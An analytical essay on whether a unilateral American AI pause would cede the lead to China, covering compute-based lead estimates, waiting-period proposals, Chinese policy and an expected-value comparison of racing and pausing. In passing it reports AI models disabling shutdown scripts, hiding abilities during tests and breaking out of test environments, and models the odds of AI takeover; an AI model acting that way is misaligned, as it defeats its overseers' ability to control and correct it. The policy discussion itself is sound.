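China's shortage of chips gives some idea of how fast its research would move without copying. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. China's relative speed, s, would then be about 0.53, and a six-month American lead would last a little over eleven months in a pause.

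Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labour here means both human and AI researchers, and compute means the chips that run their experiments. A company with equally good researchers but 3.5 times less compute would progress at 0.57 times the leader's pace. With ten times less, roughly the gap Epoch AI describes for some Chinese companies, it would progress at 0.35 times the leader's pace. If AI did all the research, labour would depend on chips too. The two speeds would then fall to 0.29 and 0.1, and a six-month lead would last 21 months and five years respectively.

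The five-year figure assumes that China would still have only a tenth of the compute at the end, which is hard to believe given how much Huawei's output could grow by 2030. The formula also covers only software improvements. But the lower speeds give defenders of a pause a serious argument, because the American lead could last longer than we would expect from today's race.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a less reassuring answer. It models the length of the tasks that AI can do, and assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that use compute. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, so the pace of progress depends on how fast compute grows rather than how much of it there is. With a tenth of America's chips, China could still match the old American pace if its stock grew as quickly as America's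 had. If the new limits on renting chips abroad halved that growth, s would fall to about 0.5.

These approaches conflict less than they seem to. A country with little compute can follow at a steady distance, as China has roughly done, because it is working on problems the leader has already shown to be solvable. It slows down when it tries to catch up, because the remaining improvements are harder to find and it has fewer chips to search with. During a pause, China would be trying to catch up. An s of around 0.5 is a reasonable guess for the first year, and it would probably be lower after that unless China's own AI began to speed up its research.

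### Calendar lead and capability lead

A country's calendar lead is how many months it is ahead, and its capability lead is how much better its models are. The two can move in opposite directions, but while both sides improve at the same steady pace, one converts directly into the other.

scaling01 reports that the length of the software tasks AI can do doubles about every four months. At that rate, a six-month lead means handling tasks 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)). If progress sped up until the doubling took two months, the same six months would mean tasks eight times as long. A month of lead is therefore worth more when progress is faster.

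Losing lead time has a large effect near the self-improvement threshold. With the threefold speed-up assumed earlier, a leader who crosses six months early makes eighteen months' worth of progress at the old rate before China crosses. If a pause had cut the lead to 3.6 months, the leader would make 10.8 months' worth, so losing 2.4 months of lead would mean losing 7.2 months' worth of progress.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive very soon without a slowdown, perhaps with a median date in early 2028. On that forecast, a six-month pause starting now would take up nearly half the time left. Jurkovic nevertheless argues that if companies haven't solved alignment by the time AI takes over AI research, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or aggressive pacing within the next six to twelve months.

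A pause would also distort the usual measure of China's lag, which relies on the release dates of American models. In the example without copying, China has closed 2.4 months of the 6-month gap by month 6, so its best model matches an American one released 3.6 months before the pause. That American model is by then 9.6 months old, so the published lag would have risen to 9.6 months while the real gap shrank to 3.6. At month 15, when China draws level, the usual method would give a lag of 15 months.

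Anyone who wanted to end a pause before the United States lost its lead would have to track the difference in scores rather than the dates. Politicians who read only the headline number would think the pause was not reducing the lead.

### What the simple formula leaves out

China might speed up during the pause as its own AI gets better at research. If its speed doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 at month 9 in the example without copying, it catches up at month 12 instead of month 15. After 18 months it is 4.8 months ahead, the same lead it would have had if it had been free to copy.

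How likely a sudden Chinese speed-up is during a one-year pause depends on how much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from AI. METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside, attributed 80 percent of the company's acceleration over the past year to AI. Tadepalli argues that this is too high. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test more ideas, and after counting that compute Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If he is right, a country that can't buy the extra chips would get much less from its AI researchers than Anthropic has. A sudden Chinese speed-up would then be less likely, though it would still be the most dangerous way for the simple formula to fail.

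American progress might also not stop completely. A rule that bans large training runs but not research would let companies go on finding better methods, which they could use as soon as training resumed. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this an algorithmic overhang. If research continued at a fraction r of its old pace, the lead after the first new training runs would be

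L − (s − r) × P.

If the lead and the pause are both six months, s is 0.4 and r is 0.3, the visible American lead would fall to 3.6 months and then recover to 5.4. The AI Futures Project notes that some of this would happen even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, because people would keep finding cheaper ways to run the models.

*Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, adds that progress speeds up after a restriction only if governments lift it suddenly (or companies evade it) and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. Catching up this way would help the United States keep its lead, but it would be less safe because it would involve the kind of sudden jump in capability that Belrose warned about.

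The United States would still have its chips after a pause. In the example with copying, China is 4.8 months ahead after 18 months. If American companies then returned to their old pace and China stayed at 0.4 months of progress per month, they would gain 0.6 months every month and catch up in eight months. The loss of the lead therefore needn't be permanent, provided China hasn't crossed the self-improvement threshold in the meantime. If it has, its speed would no longer be 0.4 and this calculation would no longer apply.

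The AI Futures Project says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But Washington might not notice in time, because Chinese companies could hide their best models, and a new American frontier model takes months to train. If the government reacted three months late and training took another three, the United States would lose three more months of its lead with s at 0.5. A country that wants to keep a two-month lead should therefore plan to restart when its lead is about five months.

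Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position, and prefers pacing because the government can keep adjusting the speed. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, doubts that companies could resume at all. He thinks AI progress now depends heavily on rising investment and investors are easily scared, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding for or interest in AI.

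If investors did flee, American companies would restart at well below their old pace, and the lead would keep shrinking after the pause ended. A short pause seems unlikely to do that much damage if companies could keep selling access to their existing models, since they would still have revenue. A pause with no end date could, because the companies have promised to spend enormous sums on data centers, expecting to have better models to run in them.

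A pause could lengthen the lead if companies used it to protect their models from theft. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" without such protection. A successful theft would reduce the lead to about zero, whatever the value of P in the formula. Better security makes a successful theft less likely, but nobody has estimated by how much, and the risk would have to fall a lot to make up for the several months of lead lost in a six-month pause.

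### What partial slowdowns would cost

Most measures companies are now discussing would slow American progress much less than a pause would. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Lifland ran these proposals through the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. With the longer wait, AI would fully take over AI research about 2 months later than it otherwise would, and nearly all white-collar jobs 3.5 to 5 months later. The 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively. Postponing a single big training run by six weeks, while research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly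 underestimates this delay.

These are medians of very wide distributions. For the 60 to 90 day wait, Lifland also assumed that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research. If companies could avoid the rule by calling their improvements minor, the delays would be shorter.

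Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model with superintelligence as the end point. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new AI model, but much shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. If all work stopped during each 14-day wait, the delay would be 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37.

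A limit on compute slows progress much more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a company that uses 64 percent of its compute to make its models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast progress after the self-improvement threshold.

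All these delays are to American progress, so calculating the remaining lead over China also requires an assumption about how much China slows down. If the United States starts with a lead of L months and is delayed by D months, while China is delayed by a fraction c of D, the remaining lead is L − (1 − c) × D. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to an assumed calendar lead of six months, and the results are illustrative calculations, not forecasts.

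| Measure | Delay to American progress | Lead left if China doesn't slow | Lead left if China slows half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | 5.9 months | Almost 6 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | 5.5 months | About 5.8 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities | About a year | China arrives 6 months earlier | Both arrive together |

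The rows use slightly different milestones, but this hardly matters because their results differ so much. Someone who says that a 14-day wait would hand the lead to China is worried about losing roughly two weeks of it. It is reasonable to worry that a strict cap on compute would hand China the lead, at least if the cap stays in place for the whole period.

The measures would also reduce the lead at different times. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a cap slows progress immediately, while a rule that makes companies do research with older models has more of its effect in the long term. So with a cap, the United States would lose much of its lead before AI does most of the research. With a long wait before companies can use new models for research, it would lose more of the lead afterwards, when each month of lead is a larger gap in capability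 but researchers can also study the most dangerous models.

### Six months or ten years

The United States keeps part of a six-month lead through a pause of P months only if s is below 6 / P. A pause of just under six months meets that condition even if China keeps up the full American pace. For the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, s has to be below 0.5 for one year and below 0.25 for two. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies an s of 0.5, so a one-year pause would use up about the whole lead, and a two-year pause would lose it unless China slows down a lot once it has nothing left to copy.

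Some researchers think safety needs far more time than that. Lifland, for example, expects it to take many years even with AI helping with the research. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the United States paused alone for ten years, it would keep its lead only if China moved at less than a twentieth of the United States' own pace before the pause. Even the lowest estimate of China's speed above, which assumes that China has a tenth of the compute and that AI does all the research, is a tenth of that pace.

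A shorter slowdown could still be worth having. In an example from the AI Futures Project, AI has a 75 percent chance of irreversibly taking over if it develops at full speed, and around a 40 percent chance with a slowdown that keeps the United States ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about the inputs, but it thinks using the lead well could prevent a large part of the danger and would leave a very large part in place. Larsen and Dean therefore want to use the year that a compute cap would provide to set up a more durable policy, such as the deal with China in *AI 2040*.

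## Would China race ahead if the United States stopped?

China would almost certainly keep developing AI if the United States stopped, but there is little public evidence that its leaders are trying to reach superintelligence first. To predict what they would do, we need to know whether they want superintelligence, whether they fear losing control of AI, and how they would react if they could take the lead because the United States had stopped. Speeches and official documents are a fair guide to what they want and fear, but a poor guide to how China would handle a lead, because it has never had one.

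### Does the leadership want superintelligence?

People who think China would race ahead often start with its 2017 national plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed immediately. A contractor and a think tank described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The plan is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but it predates ChatGPT by five years and is weak evidence that China wants superintelligence.

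China also wants to stop depending on the United States. In 2024 the state set up its third chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). ABC News reports that top leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance. An American pause would not remove this motive, since American export controls would presumably stay in force.

Company leaders state more ambitious goals than the government does. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that the company's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence, which he expected to come from AI that improves itself.

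DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu made a Chinese version of the argument against stopping in a blog post that went viral this September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post. Liu expects AI to match him within a year at his speciality, writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips. He writes that even if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would end his career, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compares that to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

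The Chinese military is another likely opponent of stopping. "Intelligentization", its word for building AI into warfare, became a formal objective in 2019. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) finds little evidence in the military's published doctrine that anyone within it favours restraint. An army can want better drones without wanting superintelligence, but it would probably resist a halt to the research behind those drones.

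The Chinese government's main AI policy, "AI Plus", sets targets for how widely people use AI, not for how capable it is. The government wants adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could probably meet these targets with models that already exist.

Beijing's decisions about chips also suggest that it isn't racing to build superintelligence. It blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would have eased its shortage of compute. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would be unlikely to reject them. Astral Codex Ten draws a similar conclusion from how calmly Chinese leaders accept that American AI might be one or two years ahead of theirs.

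China also lets its companies give away the weights of their best models, which helps competitors everywhere. It introduced new export controls on AI this autumn, but *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, concluded in October that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

This evidence is not conclusive. Beijing may have refused Nvidia's chips because it expected Washington to cut off the supply again. Open weights are a good way for a lagging competitor to win customers, and China might stop releasing them as soon as it took the lead. Still, refusing the chips and allowing the weights to be released would be serious mistakes if China's leaders were secretly racing for superintelligence.

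But a Chinese company could build superintelligence even if the country's leaders didn't want it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and their competitors would keep improving their models during an American pause because they compete with each other, and one of them might cross the self-improvement threshold without the Politburo choosing to. The objection therefore holds even if China's leaders wouldn't choose to cross, as long as they don't step in to stop it. Whether they would step in depends largely on how much they fear AI that escapes control.

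### Does it fear losing control of AI?

In July, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". A standards committee called TC260 has published an AI safety framework every year since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In the first version, the committee did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2025, the committee added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence.

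This year the TC260 committee treated the danger as less hypothetical. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it wrote that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and it called for vigilance about whether the technology would outpace people's ability to predict and control it. It also cited reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems.

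The government issued this framework on 14 September, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The same day, the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's first essay on pacing, which was partly about self-improving AI, as fearmongering.

The framework isn't a plan to slow down. TC260 names innovation and development as the first priority and complains that certain countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version wasn't binding either, though it might preview technical standards and possibly regulation.

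In May 2026 China followed with more practical guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and undo improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

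Some senior Chinese scientists go further than the government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio agreed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also names the heads of two leading state-backed laboratories, Huang Tiejun in Beijing and Zhou Bowen in Shanghai, among the most vocal scientists. Zhou's laboratory has a risk framework with "yellow lines" as warnings and "red lines" that models must not cross.

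It is less clear that the government listens to the people who worry about frontier risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy. Lee also thinks these people have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. They do have their own institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025 as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, according to a second Carnegie Endowment report (2025). Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety that summer.

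Chinese companies have made promises too. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments that AI developers made in Seoul in 2024. Others later joined a domestic pledge. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes the researcher Scott Singer, who saw in that pledge "a surprising consensus" with American developers about safeguards. Some companies have also acted. Concordia AI's briefs this autumn covered Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and Moonshot's limits on Kimi's hacking ability. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results.

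Most of the official worry, however, is about political security. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, began with it in a September essay on six kinds of AI risk. He feared that hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest, for instance with a convincing forgery of a senior leader. He called for stronger Party leadership and more domestic technology, not slower development. When an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular earlier in the year, his ministry published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users, which warned that the agent could spread misinformation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the manual drew over a million views on one social network.

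The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes official statements easy to misread. A promise of *anquan* can mean preventing runaway AI, guarding against cyberattacks or protecting the Party's hold on power. Lee asks whose control Xi has in mind when he refers to human control.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that gives a better indication of priorities. The think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority for government because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That is a reasonable description of the official position as a whole, at least until this summer. Officials recognise and study the risk, but they don't consider it urgent enough to justify giving up growth.

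Chinese leaders may worry more about unemployment. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes how fears that AI will displace workers have risen sharply over two years and apparently reached high-level Party officials. These fears could slow the spread of AI through the economy, but they give Beijing little reason to stop a laboratory from training a better model.

Some American analysts doubt that Chinese caution would hold up in an emergency. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture* quotes what it calls a relatively hawkish report by the Center for a New American Security. The Center considers AI catastrophes especially likely to start in China because the Party is pushing for faster AI, has a record of mishandling crises and censors news about accidents. The point about censorship is still strong, because a government that hides accidents makes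 it harder for its own engineers to learn from them.

### How Chinese commentators received the slowdown proposals

Chinese media gave a little coverage to the American calls for a slowdown in June and July, and the government did not respond. But within two days of Amodei's essay of 12 September, the foreign ministry had objected to it and the *Global Times* had called it a "Cold War playbook" (as translated in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)).

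The charge that the proposal aims to contain China is partly true. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that export controls and a crackdown on distillation would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a telecom analyst, told the newspaper that this contradicts Amodei's admission that pacing the whole world would require China's cooperation. Asking China for help while trying to hold it back is awkward, but it doesn't show that the fear of AI is a pretext, because someone can sincerely fear AI and also want to contain China.

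Other experts in the state press saw talk of runaway AI as only a pretext. Li Yong, a trade researcher whom Qi interviewed, thought it gave American companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not yet produced an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said Americans assume other countries would treat them as they would treat others.

Outside the state press, the reaction was milder. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that much of the Chinese technology and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. In private conversations, some influential policy experts expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing. Sheehan and Zhuang also note that when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on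 the Communist Party, the Party will answer the attack. The silence of June and July fits this explanation, though the earlier statements also attracted much less attention everywhere.

Chinese engineers are angrier than the policy experts. Zhang reports that online comments on Liu's post were overwhelmingly supportive, and that some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". She also explained Amodei's views to a well-read Chinese conference-goer, who was baffled that anyone could want export controls simply because they preferred democracy. Analysts in Beijing tend to look for a commercial or strategic motive behind such beliefs, so they easily dismiss an American warning about extinction as marketing.

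Some of the opposition has nothing to do with containment. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He opposed restrictions that hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted rules that make systems trustworthy instead. Someone with that view would probably oppose a slowdown even if it came without export controls.

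### What would an American halt change?

China gives up little by promising restraint while it is behind. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, said that his country "will not engage in reckless international competition". He compared safety to the brakes on a car, which a driver needs in order to accelerate with confidence (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*). In an online debate that DMMF started, a participant who had spent almost a decade in China called such statements "sour grapes". The participant argued that if China were closer to AGI, its government would be promising to use it to lead the world into a prosperous future.

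Sacrifices are better evidence than speeches. Moonshot gave up some of Kimi's hacking ability, and Z.ai accepted a slower release for GLM-5.3. But these measures limit what people can do with a finished model without delaying the next one. They show that Chinese companies will give up something to prevent misuse, but not whether China would give up a lead.

An American halt might make China feel less pressure to develop AI quickly. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese AI policy has alternated between prioritizing control and prioritizing growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leaders thought China was. Beijing tightened control over technology companies around 2021, when it felt confident, and relaxed it after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. If the pattern holds, catching up with a paused United States would lead China to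 regulate more. But in the past, control mostly meant censorship and curbing powerful companies, and China could do plenty of both while its models kept improving.

A halt could also prompt China to make an all-out effort to cross the self-improvement threshold before the United States resumed. Another participant in DMMF's debate argued that countries are most dangerous when they see a narrow window of opportunity. China would know that the United States still had far more chips and could restart at any time. The halt might persuade Chinese leaders that superintelligence is real and close, since the United States would be unlikely to stop its most valuable industry over marketing claims. They might then decide to pursue it or to stay away from it.

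Which of these they chose would depend on what they believed by then:

| | Leaders have little fear of losing control | Leaders are very afraid of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| They don't expect superintelligence soon | Companies continue at their usual pace | Companies continue, with stricter testing and rules for agents |
| They expect superintelligence soon | A dash is likely | China might stop too, if it trusted the United States not to resume first |

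Most of the evidence puts Beijing in the top row, somewhere between the two columns. At the start of an American pause, China would therefore probably continue at about the pace its chips and its own research allow. That pace is enough for the China objection to hold against a pause of several years, but it is less alarming than a dash because the United States would have more time to notice China's progress and respond.

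The greater danger is that China's leaders start to expect superintelligence before they fear it. This is a good reason to take seriously Smith's claim that "we need to make CHINA properly scared". People who think China is already cautious can point to its safety frameworks and its scientists. Both views are partly right. China already has officials who understand the risk and documents that describe it, but the officials who fear it most don't decide how fast China develops AI.

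American warnings may not do much to frighten Chinese leaders, since many Chinese readers assume that a warning from Anthropic serves Anthropic's interests. Evidence from China would be harder to dismiss. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment run by the British AI Security Institute, so Chinese leaders can't treat escaping models as a purely American problem. An American company that actually stopped, and lost money by stopping, would also be more convincing than one that published an essay.

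### Russia, the Gulf states and other rivals

Most analysis concerns China because no other rival is close. The *New York Times* podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* describes the United States and China as the only two countries that currently matter in shaping AI. Chinese companies and the five largest American owners of AI compute together held about three-quarters of the world's total at the end of 2025. China is the only rival with both models less than a year behind and a large chip industry of its own.

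Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but Russia has few advanced chips and no model near the frontier. Its state media mainly repeated China's side in the September debate. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) used the same summary, word for word, as the *Global Times* article it followed.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and large data centers under construction, but they rely mostly on American chips that Washington can refuse to license. They matter more as a possible refuge for researchers. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to leave countries that paused, and a Gulf state could offer them compute. The United States could largely prevent this by making compliance with the pause a condition of its chip licenses.

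More countries would become rivals during a long pause, because better algorithms would keep reducing the compute required and any government could start from open Chinese models. Worrying almost entirely about China is reasonable for a one-year pause, but over ten years an agreement between Washington and Beijing would also have to deal with countries that can't compete today.

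## Is losing the race worse than running it?

Losing the race could be a disaster, but racing could also lead to a disaster that harms the winner. Which is worse depends mainly on how likely each side is to lose control of its AI and how much a pause would raise the rival's chance of finishing first. In the example below, a unilateral pause is better as long as the rival's chance of finishing first stays under about 36 percent.

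### What coming second could mean

A country whose AI did years of research in months might design weapons that its rival couldn't counter. The main obstacle would be the rival's nuclear missiles, because a country that can answer any attack with them is very hard to coerce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists ways analysts fear AI could remove this protection. AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or run a missile defence that stops every missile.

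The winner might then keep its power forever. Dictatorships have often fallen because soldiers refused to shoot or because freer countries grew richer and stronger. AI soldiers might never refuse, and a state that dominated the world would have no stronger competitor. If China won, one-party rule could become permanent both in China and elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable.

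The loser might also get no second chance. The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, which gives its enemies time to build their own. With superintelligence, Ash writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action," so a country that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

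The geopolitical argument against a pause assumes that whoever wins the race will control what they have built. A superintelligence that escaped from an American data center would threaten Americans as much as one that escaped from a Chinese data center. Even if it weren't hostile, it could do enormous harm by using up resources that people need.

During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) recount in *The Manhattan Trap*. Others have preferred death to tyranny, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Rendall and colleagues cite a warning that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

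Winning could also end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that the company or agency that controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. A race increases this risk because the work would be hurried and secret.

### How does a better model become power over another state?

Bauschard asks what a country would be leading in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, such as if Chinese AI could attack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. Even then, he would want to know whether China could use this ability at scale.

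Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability has to be very sudden, because otherwise rivals would keep up or see it coming and interfere. The new AI also has to defeat nuclear deterrence.

A six-month lead might not meet the second condition. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. That is a large gap in drones or software, but North Korea deters the United States with missiles that are decades behind. To disarm a nuclear power, the leading country would have to find nearly every launcher, manufacture the weapons to destroy them, and trust those weapons to work the first time. If progress were a hundred times as fast, the same lead would equal fifty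 years, and nobody can say with much confidence what a country could do with that.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from weapons designed by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that people who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning, but if an AI is so far beyond us that nuclear weapons can't stop it, its makers will probably struggle to control it too.

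Bauschard accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control but then treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, because Amodei lists a Chinese loss of control as a danger in its own right. But the risk of losing control does weigh against racing to prevent a Chinese lead. Coming second is bearable if AI turns out only moderately powerful, and losing control is the bigger worry if it turns out overwhelmingly powerful. The case for racing is strongest in between, where AI can defeat a nuclear power but still does what its owners want.

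### The comparison as arithmetic

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose an American victory with AI under control is worth 1, a Chinese victory with AI under control is worth 0.3, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the United States races, it finishes first 90 percent of the time, and there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe whoever wins. Racing is then worth

0.7 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.651.

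If the United States pauses alone, the extra safety work cuts its own risk of catastrophe to 10 percent. But China finishes first with probability q, still at a 30 percent risk. Pausing is worth

(1 − q) × 0.9 × 1 + q × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.9 − 0.69q.

The two are equal when q = 0.249 / 0.69, or about 0.36. China has a 10 percent chance of winning if both race, so the pause could raise that chance by up to 26 percentage points before pausing became the worse choice.

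Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Changed assumption | Value of racing | Pausing is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 0.36 |
| A Chinese victory is as bad as catastrophe (0) | 0.630 | 0.30 |
| A Chinese victory is worth 0.6 | 0.672 | 0.48 |
| Whoever races has a 10 percent risk of catastrophe | 0.837 | 0.10 |
| Whoever races has a 50 percent risk of catastrophe | 0.465 | 0.58 |
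| A pause cuts the American risk only to 25 percent | 0.651 | 0.18 |
| The United States would win a race only 60 percent of the time | 0.504 | 0.57 |

Even if someone thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than extinction and values it at −1, pausing is still better when q is below about 0.21. This is because racing also carries some chance of a Chinese victory, along with a much higher risk of catastrophe if the United States wins.

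China's own caution matters even less. If Chinese developers took more care once nobody was close behind them, and their risk also fell to 10 percent, the threshold would rise only from 0.36 to 0.40. A safe Chinese victory is worth 0.3 in this example, so making one more likely adds little.

The example also leaves out war. If racing added a 5 percent chance of a war as bad as losing control of AI, and pausing added none, the threshold would be 0.41.

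### Which numbers do the two camps dispute?

People disagree most about the risk of catastrophe and how much a pause would reduce it. In the AI Futures Project's example, a slowdown cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to 40 percent, which gives a threshold of 0.70 if the other numbers stay the same. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a pause would halve it gets a threshold of 0.17. For that person, a pause that added even 10 percentage points to China's chances would be a mistake.

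Surveys don't settle which figure to use. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. "Bad" covers much more than extinction, so 31 percent is probably too high for this purpose.

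The camps also disagree about q, which depends heavily on the length of the pause. It is probably low for a one-year pause, but over five years China might well get enough chips, and q could exceed most of the thresholds in the table.

The length of the pause also determines how much safety work gets done. If a year or two of that work achieves what Amodei hopes, a unilateral pause might cut the risk to 10 percent while q is still fairly low. If Lifland is right that the work takes far longer, a one-year pause would be closer to the row in which the risk falls only to 25 percent. So someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still expect a short unilateral pause to achieve little.

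People argue less about the value of a Chinese victory, though it may be the hardest number to defend. In the strong version of the China objection, it is near zero. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* thinks most humans in charge of a superintelligence would produce a very good future in the long run, though their political enemies might fare terribly at first. At a value of 0.9, the threshold would be 0.77. Few American officials would accept 0.9, and it is probably too generous to a government that could never be voted out.

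### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

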